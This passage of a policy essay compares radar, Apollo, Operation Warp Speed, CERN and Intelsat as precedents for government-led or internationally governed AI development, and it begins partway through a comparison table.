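| Operation Warp Speed | Covid vaccines in very large quantities | The US government and the companies | Public trial results, private manufacturing methods | First US authorisation in December 2020, seven months after the launch |
| CERN | Basic research in particle physics | Member governments, mostly European | Published results and no military work | Discoveries including the Higgs boson in 2012; still running |
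| Intelsat | A worldwide network of communications satellites | Telecommunications bodies in the member countries | Open to new members | First satellite in 1965; became a private company in 2001 |

Radar is the best guide to how armed forces might adopt AI. In 1940 the Tizard mission brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, a British device that made powerful, compact radar possible. Engineers at the Radiation Laboratory in Massachusetts then developed it into a wide range of equipment. Their work had no single end point. Crews used a set in combat, reported its faults, and later got a better one. Radar also had many civilian uses, but in 1940 the government was by far the most important customer, so it could decide what the engineers worked on. The Pentagon cannot do this so easily with AI companies that have millions of other customers.

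Apollo suggests that a democracy can run a huge technical project in public. Levin and Maas put its peak cost at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's, but Congress knew what it was paying for. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and it still met its deadline for landing on the Moon. A government project can therefore pause for safety even during a race. It helped that investigators could take the burnt capsule apart, and that everyone knew what the astronauts had to do next. An AI project would have neither advantage. Apollo also shows that governments race for prestige, which Hatz reports as a possible parallel with the rivalry between the United States and China.

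A government that wants to speed up private companies without taking them over could learn more from Operation Warp Speed. Officials supported six vaccine candidates based on three technologies. They ordered doses and helped pay for manufacturing before trials had shown which vaccines worked. The companies ran the development, and a separate regulator judged the results. This approach would suit AI products that the public needs and the market undersupplies, such as tools for repairing security holes in old hospital software. It would suit frontier models less well, because companies already fund those. The government would also need to specify exactly what it was buying, which is easier for a vaccine that prevents a disease than for a model that is safe.

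CERN is a good precedent for publicly funded AI research that anyone can use. Its members share machines that no university could afford, and they publish what they find. The Large Hadron Collider, its biggest machine, cost about $475 million a year to build, over roughly ten years, according to Levin and Maas. The four technology companies planned to spend that yearly amount about every six hours in 2026. A laboratory with CERN's budget therefore couldn't train frontier models, but it could study how models fail and develop better safety tests. Openness works at CERN partly because no country loses an advantage when everyone learns about the Higgs boson. It would work for safety tests too, unless the tests revealed how to make a model more dangerous.

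Intelsat is most useful as a precedent for dividing ownership and votes when one country has most of the technology, which is why Forethought chose it as a model. The American company Comsat began with about 61 per cent of the investment, and the American share fell as more countries joined. The United States had good reason to accept a smaller share, because an international telephone call needs a ground station at each end and most of those stations would be abroad. A frontier model is useful without a foreign partner, so only the countries that supply the chips and the machines to make them could hope for similar terms.
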